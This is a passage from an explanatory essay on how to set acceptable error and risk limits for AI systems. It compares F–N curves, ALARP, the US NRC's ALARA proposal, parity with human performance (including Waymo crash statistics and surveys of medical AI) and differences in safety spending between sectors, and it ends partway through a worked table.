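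The main reply is that somebody has to choose that weight. HSE noted in 2001 that there were no generally agreed weights for comparing deaths, such as that of a child with that of an elderly person. It admitted that F–N curves had drawbacks but found them useful "in the absence of much else". A line is also easy to check, and a company can't justify exceeding it by claiming large benefits. But choosing the slope already requires a judgement about how much worse large accidents are, so F–N limits don't avoid the question that Evans and Verlander want regulators to answer. A reasonable compromise is to use the line to identify plants that need closer scrutiny and average harm to compare the options for fixing them.

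### What counts as one activity

An F–N limit applies to one activity at a time, so somebody must decide where an activity begins and ends. HSE counts all the chemical units that one company controls on one site as a single activity, and it also counts a whole cross-country pipeline as one. If the owner of a site could divide it between two companies, each company would get its own limit.

What counts as one activity matters a lot for AI. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same medical AI, and each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a faulty update kills one patient in every hospital. If each hospital counts as a separate activity, each has a single death with a frequency of 100 per million years. The limit on the British line is 10,000, so each hospital passes by a factor of 100. If the AI counts as one activity, the same update is an accident that kills 1,000 people. The limit for that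 is 10 per million years, so the AI fails by a factor of 10. HSE's treatment of pipelines suggests counting the AI as one activity, since one company controls the update.

Other AI harms would exceed neither kind of limit. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, and its bad advice gives each of them a 1 in 2 million chance of dying in a year. About 50 of them would die each year, but every user's risk would be in the broadly acceptable region, and the deaths would happen separately, so they would never appear on the F–N curve as a disaster.

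ALARP covers this case because the duty to take reasonably practicable precautions still applies in the lowest region. Preventing 50 deaths is worth about £120 million a year, so the developer would have to take any precaution that prevented them at that cost or less. The best argument for using ALARP for AI is that this duty grows with the number of people at risk, whereas a fixed limit on the error rate or on each user's risk does not.

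### Who does the costing

ALARP usually leaves the calculation to the company, which knows its equipment best but also pays for any precaution. For instance, UKOPA, an association of British pipeline operators, publishes its own guide, *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), and chose new cost examples for the latest edition. In comments on HSE's guidance, UKOPA noted that companies could decide whether to include some items, and that lost business, market share and reputation could sometimes dominate the result.

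Suppose a £5 million precaution would remove a 10% chance that a pipeline explodes during its lifetime, killing two people. On average the precaution prevents 0.2 deaths, a benefit valued at about £480,000, so it costs more than ten times its safety benefit. But an explosion would also cost the company £40 million in repairs and lost production. Avoiding a 10% chance of that loss is worth £4 million, which cuts the net cost to £1 million, or about twice the safety benefit. If the company must take any precaution that costs up to three times its safety benefit, it must take this one only if the calculation includes the company's own avoided losses.

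HSE's 2001 rules support the second calculation. Companies deduct what they save by avoiding property damage and lost production from the cost, but not gains from a better reputation or lower insurance premiums. The rules don't correct a company's wrong estimates, but HSE acknowledges that companies are likely to have limited information about how often accidents happen and how many people would die, and tells them to check whether the conclusion changes when those figures do.

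A company also counts only the risks it controls. In HSE's example, a railway operator that raises fares to pay for safety need not consider whether some passengers will switch to cars, which are more dangerous, although the government might. An AI developer would likewise ignore patients who can't afford a doctor and lose access to a chatbot because extra safeguards made it too expensive. A government that used ALARP for AI would have to count those patients itself.

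Defenders of ALARP can point out that the company has to prove its case, that inspectors and courts can reject its figures, and that it can't use a calculation to excuse itself from good practice. These protections are fairly strong for a factory but weaker for AI, where there is less established good practice and outsiders often can't see the error data. HSE recognised that good practice might not exist for new or little-studied hazards, and then the decision depends more on the calculation. Regulators could strengthen the protections for AI by publishing good practice for common uses and requiring developers to disclose how they reached their figures.

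### The dispute over ALARA

American radiation rules contain a similar duty, to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Nuclear plants, hospitals and laboratories must stay below fixed dose limits and reduce doses further where they reasonably can. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider this duty and to consider relying on fixed limits instead. The Energy Department had already cut mentions of ALARA by March 2026, according to *NRC Mulls Changes to Radiation Safety Requirements* (Zhang, 2026).

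The NRC proposed removing ALARA from its rules in July 2026. Companies would instead have to take specified measures that get stricter as workers' doses approach the limits. The NRC argues that ALARA is too subjective, which leads to excessive caution and can make enforcement inconsistent. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said that clearer rules would help companies build new, smaller reactors faster (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). The proposal was open for comment until 31 August, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules*, and the NRC expected to finalise it within months. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, still treats the tolerability of risk as central to its decisions.

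Critics worry that doses will rise towards the limits. The NRC replies that it isn't changing the main dose limits, that these are well below the levels associated with health effects, and that it expects industry practice to keep doses low. However, the proposal would let some workers exceed a yearly limit if they stayed within a multi-year limit. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports that the proposal would also raise the limits on doses from a plant's discharges.

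The reply about health effects also fits badly with the rest of the proposal. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) points out that the NRC would keep the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. The usual estimate is one death for every 2,000 person-rem, where one person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person. US workers may receive up to 5 rem a year, which would add about 1 in 400 to a worker's lifetime risk of dying of cancer. That is 2.5 times HSE's upper limit for a year's work. If the model is right, the dose limit alone is not very protective, and much of the protection comes from the duty to keep doses below it.

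The NRC's point about subjectivity is stronger, since "reasonably" means little without a number, but a regulator can fix that by publishing a price. AIP gives $5,200 per person-rem avoided as an example of a reasonable cost. At that price, a plant should spend up to $26,000 a year on shielding that spares 50 workers a tenth of a rem each per year. That works out to about $10 million per death prevented, somewhat below the value US transport officials use.

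The NRC estimates that the proposal would save industry and regulators about $10.5 million a year. At the same price per person-rem, that equals the cost of about 2,000 extra person-rem. On these rough figures, the change would do more harm than good if it raised total doses by more than that each year, which is enough to cause about one more death a year.

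## One benchmark for every system: as safe as a human

Unlike the cost-of-errors formula and ALARP, the principle of parity with humans does not require anyone to decide how much to spend on preventing a death. It permits an AI system that makes no more errors, or does no more harm, than the person or system it replaces. If triage nurses miss 16 emergencies in every 100, an AI that does their job may miss 16 too. Patients are already exposed to the nurses' mistakes, so an AI that makes as many leaves them no worse off.

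The French railway rule that a new system must be "globally at least as good" as the old one is a version of parity. "Globally" means overall, so a designer may accept slightly more platform falls if better signalling prevents enough collisions to offset them.

In 2017 an ethics commission set up by Germany's transport minister proposed a similar rule for driverless cars. It said authorities should license them only if they were expected to do less harm than human drivers, which it called a "positive balance of risks". This is a little stricter than parity because it requires an improvement. British law goes further by comparing driverless cars with careful and competent drivers, not average ones.

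Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, made the best-known case for a low safety threshold in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They modelled US road deaths under policies that allowed driverless cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. The 10% policy, which allowed the cars earliest, saved more lives than the others in nearly every scenario, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands over several decades.

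Suppose human drivers would kill 40,000 people a year if they did all the driving, and self-driving cars that are 10% safer take over a tenth of it. That saves about 400 lives a year, so if a country waits ten years for better cars, about 4,000 more people die. Waiting makes sense only if it leads to much better cars that the country would not otherwise get, but Kalra and Groves assumed that the cars would keep improving once they were on the road.

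The model's weak point is how people react to crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) note in *Rise of the machines* that single crashes shut down two driverless programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise taxi later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Cars only 10% safer than human drivers would have many such crashes. If each one set the technology back by a year or two, early release might save fewer lives than the model predicts.

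### How Waymo's cars compare with human drivers

Driverless taxis are the best test of parity so far, because companies must report their crashes to the US road safety regulator and at least one of them also publishes its mileage. That company is Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas, leaving out freeways, and counts crashes whoever was at fault:

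| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Someone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The second row is based on about 180 crashes, and its range is 79% to 85%.

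Waymo does not yet report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough to get a statistically significant result. At the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, its cars would have been in about six fatal crashes over this distance. If they had been in only three, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Waymo has an interest in the result. Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, and they used a different method. They read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles between 2021 and 2024, and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 159 of them. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which covered about 50 million miles in that time. That is 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers reported to the police, with a confidence interval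 of 60% to 75%. The researchers thought the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main cause of about 10 of the 64.

The size of the reduction depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put it at 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. IIHS does neither, and its figure covers a wider area that includes Oakland. Waymo's cars have 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco than human drivers by Waymo's figures, and 76% fewer by IIHS's.

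The adjustment for unreported crashes has a smaller effect. Waymo assumes that the police never hear about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes. Without that assumption, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

Empty cars also make the result look better than it should, because they have fewer people to hurt. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked at crashes of all companies' driverless vehicles that were serious enough to compare with police data. Someone was hurt in 28% of them, against 66% of human drivers' crashes. When Jang counted only driverless vehicles with passengers, the figure rose to 44%, so empty vehicles explain about 42% of the gap. This gap is in how severe crashes are, not how often they happen. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board,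 and that airbag crashes fell about as much as injury crashes.

An empty car puts fewer people in danger. A regulator testing for parity with human drivers should count that benefit if it cares about harm, but correct for empty cars if it wants to know whether the software drives better than a person.

Waymo's cars pass the parity test on nearly all of these comparisons. The exception was Austin, where the IIHS study found a crash rate 3% above the human one, but only two crashes were involved. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there, with 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. These results cover only Waymo's cars. Most of its competitors don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates, and a law based on parity would have to make them disclose their mileage.

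### What people ask for

When researchers ask people what error rates they would accept, most want AI to do better than humans. In 2022, a hospital in Copenhagen started using an AI to grade knee arthritis on X-rays, and it got the first patient wrong. The team then asked staff at a morning meeting what error rates they would accept from humans and from AI on this task. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) report in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* that staff would accept, on average, 11.3% from humans and 6.8% from AI.

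This was an informal phone poll of 44 people, including secretaries, and everybody answered the question about humans first. The researchers left out one person who would have accepted an 80% error rate from AI. With that person included, the AI figure would be about 8.4%, still below the human figure.

The AI's actual error rate in an earlier test was 13%, and human readers' was 10–14%, both judged against experts. The AI therefore did about as well as the people it was meant to relieve, but its error rate was about twice what staff would accept from it. The error rate staff would accept from humans was also near the low end of the range that humans achieve.

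A larger Swedish survey in 2025 asked for sensitivity and specificity separately. Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, sent a questionnaire to 500 doctors and 500 other adults chosen at random. About 225 doctors and 155 of the others replied. The researchers described three situations, told people how well humans do in each, and asked how many mistakes an AI should be allowed. For chest pain the answers were:

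| | Nurse | Doctors' demand of AI | Public's demand of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (emergencies referred) | 84% | 95% | 100% |
| Specificity (others not referred) | 34% | 50% | 50% |

The other two situations, sore throats and spotting heart attacks on an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), showed a similar pattern.

Suppose 1,000 people call about chest pain and 100 of them have an emergency. The nurse misses 16 emergencies and refers 594 people who don't need it. An AI that met the doctors' demand would miss 5 and refer 450 unnecessarily. The public demands that an AI miss none, which can't be guaranteed because no test can prove that a system will never miss an emergency. Arvidsson points out in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* that an AI could catch every case by classifying everybody as sick, but it would be useless. It would also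 fail the public's other demand, for fewer unnecessary referrals.

Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, surveyed 122 dermatologists in Australia, about 16% of those invited. If an AI were to help dermatologists with diagnosis, 52% wanted it to be at least as accurate as the best dermatologist, compared with 63% in a similar survey published in 2021. Only 38% wanted this if the AI were to help less specialised health workers screen for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. That fits the parity principle, because those workers know less about skin cancer than dermatologists do.

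Safety demands on driverless cars are higher still. Liu, Yang and Xu surveyed 499 people in China for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), and concluded that the cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be tolerable. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about 100 times lower than today's. Waymo reports that its cars have 5.6 times fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which would meet the four-to-five-times standard, though the IIHS figure for all reportable crashes, about three times fewer, would fall short.

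### Is it unfair to expect more of a machine?

Some road safety officials favor this benchmark. Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents US state road safety offices. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complained that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but quietly accept the record of human drivers.

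Psychologists have found biases that could explain this. In a 2021 paper, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan attributed this to people's distrust of algorithms and to most drivers' belief that they are better than average. Drivers who believe this see little point in a car that is only safer than the average driver.

Most drivers can be safer than average. Suppose nine drivers in ten crash once in 100 years, and the tenth, who drinks, crashes once in 10. The average is 1.9 crashes per driver every 100 years. If everyone switched to a car that matched this average, the total number of crashes would stay the same, but the risk would nearly double for nine drivers in ten, and they'd be right to refuse it.

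Another reason to expect more from a machine is that its errors repeat. *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* (Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 16 women at a Stockholm hospital that was testing AI in breast screening. Most expected the AI to make no mistakes but forgave radiologists' mistakes as human. Two argued that an AI's mistakes could be catastrophic because they are systematic, whereas one radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage.

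An AI can match a radiologist's error rate on a single reading and still leave patients worse off over several years. Suppose two radiologists each miss one cancer in five, and their misses are independent. If both read every mammogram, together they miss only 4% of cancers. Now suppose an AI also misses one in five, but always the same kind of tumour. Running it twice doesn't help, and it will miss the same tumour again at the next screening. Real radiologists also tend to miss the same difficult tumours, so 4% is optimistic, but their mistakes are probably less alike than those of two copies of one program.

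This doesn't necessarily call for a lower error rate. The hospital could have a human do the second reading, as in the Stockholm trial. Repeated errors may also be easier to fix, because once engineers find the kind of tumour the AI misses, they may be able to correct every copy at once, while retraining thousands of radiologists would take years. That only works if somebody checks for patterns in the misses.

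Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that staff forgive each other's mistakes partly because they know and like each other, but that doesn't help a patient who gets the wrong diagnosis. They also point out that most medical AI is "locked", so it gives the same answer about an X-ray on day 100 as on day one and can't learn from its mistakes as a new colleague would. This is a better reason to be stricter with AI, though it is weaker if the manufacturer updates the system regularly.

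Demands for lower error rates than people now achieve aren't limited to AI, either. Most of the Dutch family doctors surveyed for *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* would accept missing 0.1–1.0% of cases of acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart). The estimated rate at the time was 0.5–5.0%. The Swedish survey told people how well nurses did but asked only what they would accept from an AI, so some respondents may have wanted better care from anyone. The Copenhagen poll asked about both humans and AI, so it is better evidence of a double standard, but it is very small.

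A stricter limit than parity therefore seems reasonable where errors repeat, or where the estimate of the AI's error rate is uncertain enough to need a margin. Demanding perfection is harder to defend when the people who would otherwise do the job are far from perfect. Arvidsson and colleagues note that even a modestly accurate AI can be worth having if it saves money and staff time or gives more people access to care.

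### Which human, and with what help?

A benchmark of "as good as a human" needs to specify which human. *Identifying the diagnostic utility of artificial intelligence for elbow effusion detection* pools studies of AI that looks for fluid in the elbow joint, often a sign of a fracture. The AI caught 92.7% of cases and doctors caught 94.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the doctors included trainees as well as senior staff, so an AI could match the group and still do worse than the senior doctor who would otherwise have checked the scan. The AI's confidence interval was also wide, from 75% to 98%. To establish parity, a regulator would need to set the largest acceptable gap between the AI and doctors in advance, as the MASAI trial did, because the lack of a significant difference is not enough.

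For cars, the usual benchmark is the average crash rate of all human drivers. That average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Teoh and colleagues say that beating it does not make a car "safe". There is no separate crash rate for careful drivers, but on the IIHS figures they would have to crash about a third as often as the average to match Waymo's cars. This is possible, but even careful drivers get hit by other people, which limits how low their crash rate can go.

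The human benchmark also depends on the car the human drives. Swiss Re, an insurance company, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which tend to have better safety features. The newer cars therefore had roughly a fifth fewer claims than cars in general. This difference hardly matters for Waymo, but a system only 10% safer than the average car would be less safe than an ordinary driver in a new one.

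Doctors increasingly work with AI. In the MASAI trial, AI-supported reading caught more breast cancers than two radiologists without AI. An AI working alone that only matched the two radiologists would pass a parity test against standard practice, but it would catch fewer cancers than hospitals already can with AI-supported reading. A regulator should therefore compare a new system with the best realistic alternative, and repeat the comparison as that alternative improves.

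Parity also doesn't determine whether a system is as safe as a human when it is better on one kind of error and worse on another. An AI that caught 95% of the emergencies in the Swedish chest-pain example but had a specificity of only 30% would miss 11 fewer emergencies per 1,000 callers than the nurse and refer 36 more people unnecessarily. It would be better than the nurse if a missed emergency is more than about three times as bad as an unnecessary referral. Someone has to decide whether it is, a judgement that parity was supposed to make unnecessary.

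Where experts decide what the right answer is, as in grading arthritis, an AI can never score better than they do. If it detected something real that they couldn't see, this would count as an error.

Even a well-chosen benchmark doesn't measure how much people use the system. If robotaxis are cheap enough that people take them instead of walking or catching a train, they can cause more crashes in total despite a lower rate per mile. Waymo's injury crash rate is 18% of the human rate, so 100 Waymo miles, including those driven empty, cause as many injury crashes as 18 human miles. The total goes up if fewer than 18 of those 100 miles replace miles that people would have driven themselves. Waymo replies that robotaxis would have to increase total driving by more than 80%, but this is the wrong test. A rise in total crashes seems unlikely for a taxi service today, but a similar rise in total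 harm is possible for other AI systems that cost almost nothing to use.

Finally, parity lets a developer stop improving safety too soon. Suppose a driverless car is already much safer than human drivers, and a cheap software change would prevent ten more deaths a year. ALARP would require the change, but parity would not. Where humans do a job badly, as eye doctors did in some of the retinopathy studies, parity sets a very low standard.

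### Tasks that nobody does

Sometimes only some people have access to the human alternative. Suppose half of the people with diabetes in a region see an eye doctor, who catches 73% of cases of diabetic eye disease. That finds about 37% of all cases in the region. An AI in local clinics that caught only 60% but reached nine people in ten would find 54%. It would fail a comparison with the eye doctor, even though it would find many more cases than the region finds now. The fairest comparison here is with the care patients would actually get, but a regulator should also check that the AI doesn't draw people away from the eye doctor, since those patients would be worse off.

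In other cases, there is no human to compare with. No police officer could check three million passers-by against a list of wanted people, as the Metropolitan Police's cameras do. A regulator could compare a new system with older technology, as the FDA does when it clears most medical devices, but this can carry old mistakes forward. It could also compare outcomes with and without the system, which is close to what people who work on frontier AI call marginal risk. But there were no false camera alerts before the cameras arrived, so a strict rule of "no more errors than before" would ban them. To allow them, the regulator would have to count the arrests as a benefit and decide how many false alerts each arrest is worth, as the cost-of-errors formula requires.

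## Whether the differences between sectors are justified

Regulators in some sectors make companies spend far more to prevent a death than regulators in others. People who favor a single principle tend to call this wasteful, because the same money could save more lives elsewhere. Defenders of sector-specific standards answer that risks differ in ways that matter morally. For example, a skier chose the danger, while a family living beside a chemical plant may have had little choice.

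### The case that the differences are waste

Suppose one field spends £10 million for each life it saves and another spends £1 million. Moving £10 million from the first field to the second loses one life and saves ten, so nine more people live at no extra cost. Moving more money keeps saving lives overall until the second field runs out of cheap measures and saving one more life costs the same in both.

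*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), by Tammy Tengs, John Graham and colleagues, compiled published American cost estimates for 587 measures that reduce the risk of early death. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 in medicine, $48,000 in injury prevention and $2.8 million in the control of toxic substances. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved.

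Tengs and Graham then estimated what better choices could achieve, a calculation Tengs explained in a 1997 report for the National Center for Policy Analysis (NCPA), an American think tank. The 185 measures for which they had national figures together cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures first would have saved 1.23 million years. Tengs and Graham put the difference at about 60,000 lives a year.

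In one example, Tengs compares two small programmes. Screening black newborns for sickle cell anaemia, an inherited blood disease, cost $236 per year of life saved, and about a fifth of these babies went unscreened. Controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life saved. Moving $45,000 a year from emissions control to screening would have gained 192 years of life annually and, at $5.4 million per year of life, lost about three days.

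Jonathan Wolff (2006), in *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*, describes a similar contrast in Britain. About six rail passengers a year died in accidents, compared with about 3,500 people on the roads. The railways had spent about £585 million on equipment that reduces the risk of a train passing a red light and hitting another, or £5 million to £20 million per life saved. A more complete system would have cost close to £100 million per passenger life saved, at a time when the government valued preventing a death at a little over £1 million. However, most supporters of the more complete system wanted it for its commercial benefits, so the money would have bought more than safety.

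Extra caution can cause deaths. After a broken rail derailed a train at Hatfield in 2000 and killed four people, the industry slowed trains across the network while it checked the track. Services became so unreliable that many passengers drove instead. By one estimate, this caused up to five extra road deaths in the first month, though Wolff notes that the estimate has no stated source.

Mistaken beliefs may explain some of these choices. When researchers asked about 1,000 people how many passengers die in British rail accidents each year, the average guess was 99. According to *Risk Within Reason*, people also have great difficulty telling a risk of 1 in 10 million from a risk of 1 in 100,000. If voters can't tell such risks apart, ministers have little reason to spend less on the smaller one.

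### What the 60,000 lives depend on

The estimate of 60,000 lives has serious problems. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, the law professor Lisa Heinzerling (2002) checked the 90 environmental measures among the 185 and found that the EPA had put only 11 into effect. Tengs had testified that the calculation treated just 20 of the 185 measures as entirely unused, so it must have counted at least 59 rules the EPA never put into effect as at least partly in use. Tengs replied that experts thought some companies might have taken such precautions anyway. Heinzerling finds this implausible, because companies rarely volunteer to spend millions on cleaner air for other people. If she is right, the estimate includes lives saved by moving money that nobody was spending.

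Tengs and Graham also counted some measures more than once. The emission controls at phosphorus plants appear five times among the 185. In the larger collection, arsenic controls at glass plants are listed at both $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life saved, because two analysts estimated the cost differently.

Their method also discounted future years of life by 5% a year, so a year saved 42 years from now counted as about an eighth of a year. This makes rules against cancer-causing chemicals look expensive, because the cancers usually appear decades after exposure. The method also left out the benefits of preventing non-fatal illness or damage to wildlife.

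Heinzerling was not a neutral critic, having opposed Graham's appointment to the White House office that reviews regulations. But the criticisms are specific, and some use Tengs's own figures. Over half of the possible gain came from medicine, and less than 2% came from moving money between EPA programmes. The calculation was therefore poor evidence for the popular claim that government regulation was killing 60,000 Americans a year.

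The differences in cost are harder to dismiss. American hospitals were doing both heart transplants, which cost $158,000 per year of life saved, and sickle cell screening, which cost $236. The case for moving money is strongest in cases like this, where one government or insurer might pay for both.

Error limits usually work differently, because they control what separate companies spend. If an aviation regulator allowed a higher failure rate, the airline would keep the savings or cut its fares, and no hospital would receive the money. In the £10 million example, one person would die and nobody would be saved. A hospital choosing between safer versions of two AI systems has a single budget, so it should compare what each upgrade costs per death prevented. Lawmakers writing an AI law for both airlines and hospitals can't assume that money saved in one will reach the other.

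### The case that the differences are reasonable

The best-known figure supporting sector-specific limits comes from Starr's 1969 study of accident records, which concluded that the public accepts roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones. If that were right, a single limit would be far too strict for voluntary activities or far too lax for involuntary ones.

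Otway and Cohen reworked Starr's data and found little support for the figure. Starr's curve for involuntary risks rested on four points: cars, airliners, electric power and natural hazards. Many people would call driving and flying voluntary. The point for natural hazards had no measured benefit, so its place along the benefit axis was arbitrary. When Otway and Cohen left it out and fitted new curves, those for voluntary and involuntary risks crossed, so no single ratio separated them. They still thought that people accept a risk more readily if they can control or avoid it.

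In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to rate 30 activities and technologies for risk, benefit and nine other features, such as whether people choose the risk. Two broad dimensions accounted for most of the pattern. One was dread, which was high for dangers that seemed catastrophic, deadly and frightening. The other was how new and poorly understood a danger seemed. Participants also tended to accept more risk from activities with greater benefits.

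*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeats the 1978 study with 75 Americans recruited online. The ranking of the 30 items by risk had barely changed, and dread had become more influential, but the link between benefit and acceptable risk had disappeared.

Their participants also didn't always want the biggest safety improvements in what they dreaded most. On a seven-point scale, they gave nuclear power 5.3 for dread and cars 2.6. Yet those who had been thinking about risks wanted nuclear power to be 2.5 times safer and cars to be 7.9 times safer. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, but participants on average found the current level of risk from them about acceptable. The exact multiples mean little with only 75 people, but a regulator couldn't set limits simply by ranking public fears.

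Wolff defends some of the differences without relying on any particular ratio. Critics who call the differences wasteful assume that the only aim of safety policy is to prevent as many deaths as possible. If a government also wants people to feel safe, it may reasonably spend more on the dangers they fear. Wolff doubts that it could correct false fears with better information instead, because public information campaigns are expensive, rarely change attitudes much and come from officials whom many people distrust. Expensive safety devices that do little to prevent deaths might even be the cheapest way to calm people.

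This is a reasonable argument for some spending on reassurance, but a government that accepts it should state how much it is spending. The government at the time valued preventing a death at £1 million, so a railway that spent £100 million per life saved would be spending about £99 million of it on something else. People who knew this might want less reassurance. Fear could also lead to strict limits on an AI system in the news and loose limits on a more dangerous but little-known one.

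Wolff also thinks that analysts should consider what causes a danger, as well as how likely and how severe it is. Suppose two patients have the same chance of dying from a missed tumour. One has a tumour that no scan can show, and the other has a kind that a software company knew its product missed. Many people would want a regulator to be tougher on the company, even if the same effort spent on invisible tumours would save as many patients. *Valuation of health and safety benefits* describes how HSE took such attitudes seriously enough to commission research on whether people care about a victim's age and who was to blame.

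In other work, Wolff distinguishes risky situations by who decides, who benefits and who bears the risk. A patient who asks an AI for a second opinion does all three. When an employer uses AI to reject job applicants, the employer decides and saves money, while good applicants bear the risk of being wrongly rejected. Even if both systems do the same total harm, a wrongly rejected applicant has a complaint that the patient doesn't, which is a moral reason for a stricter limit on the employer's system. There is also a practical reason, because an employer has less incentive to correct mistakes that hurt other people.

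Whether a risk is concentrated or spread thinly may also matter. In *What is the value of preventing a fatality?*, Wolff imagines being paid to play Russian roulette with a gun that has two million chambers and one bullet. Many people might play for £1. If they valued risk in proportion to its size, they should also accept £1 million to play with a two-chamber gun, which would give them a 50% chance of dying. Refusing that offer doesn't seem irrational. Khlaaf and Myers West describe Starr's similar view that disabling one person for a year can be worse than disabling 365 people for a day each.

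A single price per death does not account for how large a risk each person faces. Suppose one AI system exposes 100 patients to a 1 in 100 chance of death, and another exposes a million people to a 1 in a million chance. Each causes one death on average, so the usual value of a statistical life would justify the same spending on both. Wolff's example suggests spending more to protect the 100 patients.

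### What Germans would accept

In *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021) surveyed 3,086 people, representative of German adults, to test whether people want different error rates in different fields. Everyone answered questions about the credit-scoring algorithms that German lenders and landlords use to judge whether a customer will pay. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to answer about either algorithms or human experts in three other tasks: predicting whether offenders will commit another crime, choosing job applicants and judging whether someone lives healthily.

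For each task, respondents imagined 100 people of one kind, such as 100 people who really were insolvent. They estimated how many the system would get wrong and then gave the largest number they would accept. The answers for algorithms were far apart:

| Task | Gap between estimated and accepted false positives | Gap for false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | 14 points | 14 points |
| Predicting reoffending | 18 points | 21 points |
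| Choosing job applicants | 17 points | 17 points |
| Judging healthy living | 17 points | 16 points |

People typically expected 20% to 30% of decisions to be wrong and would accept only 5% to 7%. The real systems are wrong much more often than people would accept. If the two kinds of error are equally common, the published accuracy scores imply error rates of roughly 19% for the German credit system and 32% for COMPAS, an American program that predicts reoffending.

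The accepted rates were similar in all four fields, although a wrong prediction of reoffending can keep someone in prison and a wrong health rating may only raise an insurance premium. This gives little support to setting rates by sector. The similarity may also mean that people found the question hard and named a small number. The interviewers had only eight minutes for all the questions and always asked for the estimate first.

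Similar error rates can have very different results, depending on how common the predicted outcome is. About 2.1% of German borrowers default within a year. Among 1,000 of them, respondents on average wanted the system to catch 20 of the 21 defaulters and would accept 58 false alarms. Nearly three-quarters of the people it flagged would therefore be creditworthy. About 31% of the American offenders reoffended, so if a program missed 6% of those who reoffended and wrongly flagged 6% of those who didn't, only about one in eight of the people it flagged would be flagged wrongly. Respondents gave their answers without seeing these consequences.

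Some answers reflected people's own interests. Those who had been unemployed in the past ten years were more willing to let an algorithm rate unsuitable applicants as suitable. People with higher incomes accepted fewer credit errors, and both they and women were less willing to let an algorithm miss future offenders. These effects were small, and self-interest alone doesn't explain the credit answers. Respondents accepted more false alarms than missed defaulters, although about 98% of Germans pay their debts and could be harmed only by false alarms.

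Respondents to the German survey did not consistently hold algorithms to a stricter standard than experts. They accepted slightly fewer errors from algorithms in hiring, but the differences elsewhere were small or mixed. In the Copenhagen and Swedish surveys, by contrast, most people wanted AI to beat humans. The Copenhagen respondents answered questions about both AI and humans, which may have encouraged them to give different answers, while each German respondent answered questions about only one of the two in these three tasks. The German survey is therefore better evidence on this point, at least for these tasks.

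### Which differences survive a shared rule

A shared price per life would still produce unequal error limits. Suppose a regulator values preventing a death at £2 million and requires every AI developer to keep halving its error rate until the next halving would cost more than the deaths it prevents are worth. People use each system a million times a year, and each starts with a 1% error rate:

| System | Errors that kill someone | Yearly cost of each halving | Final error rate |
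|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-dose checker | 1 in 1,000 | £1 million | about 0.06% |
| Scan reader | 1 in 1,000 | £4 million | 0.25% |
| Appointment assistant | 1 in 1 million | £1 million | 1% |

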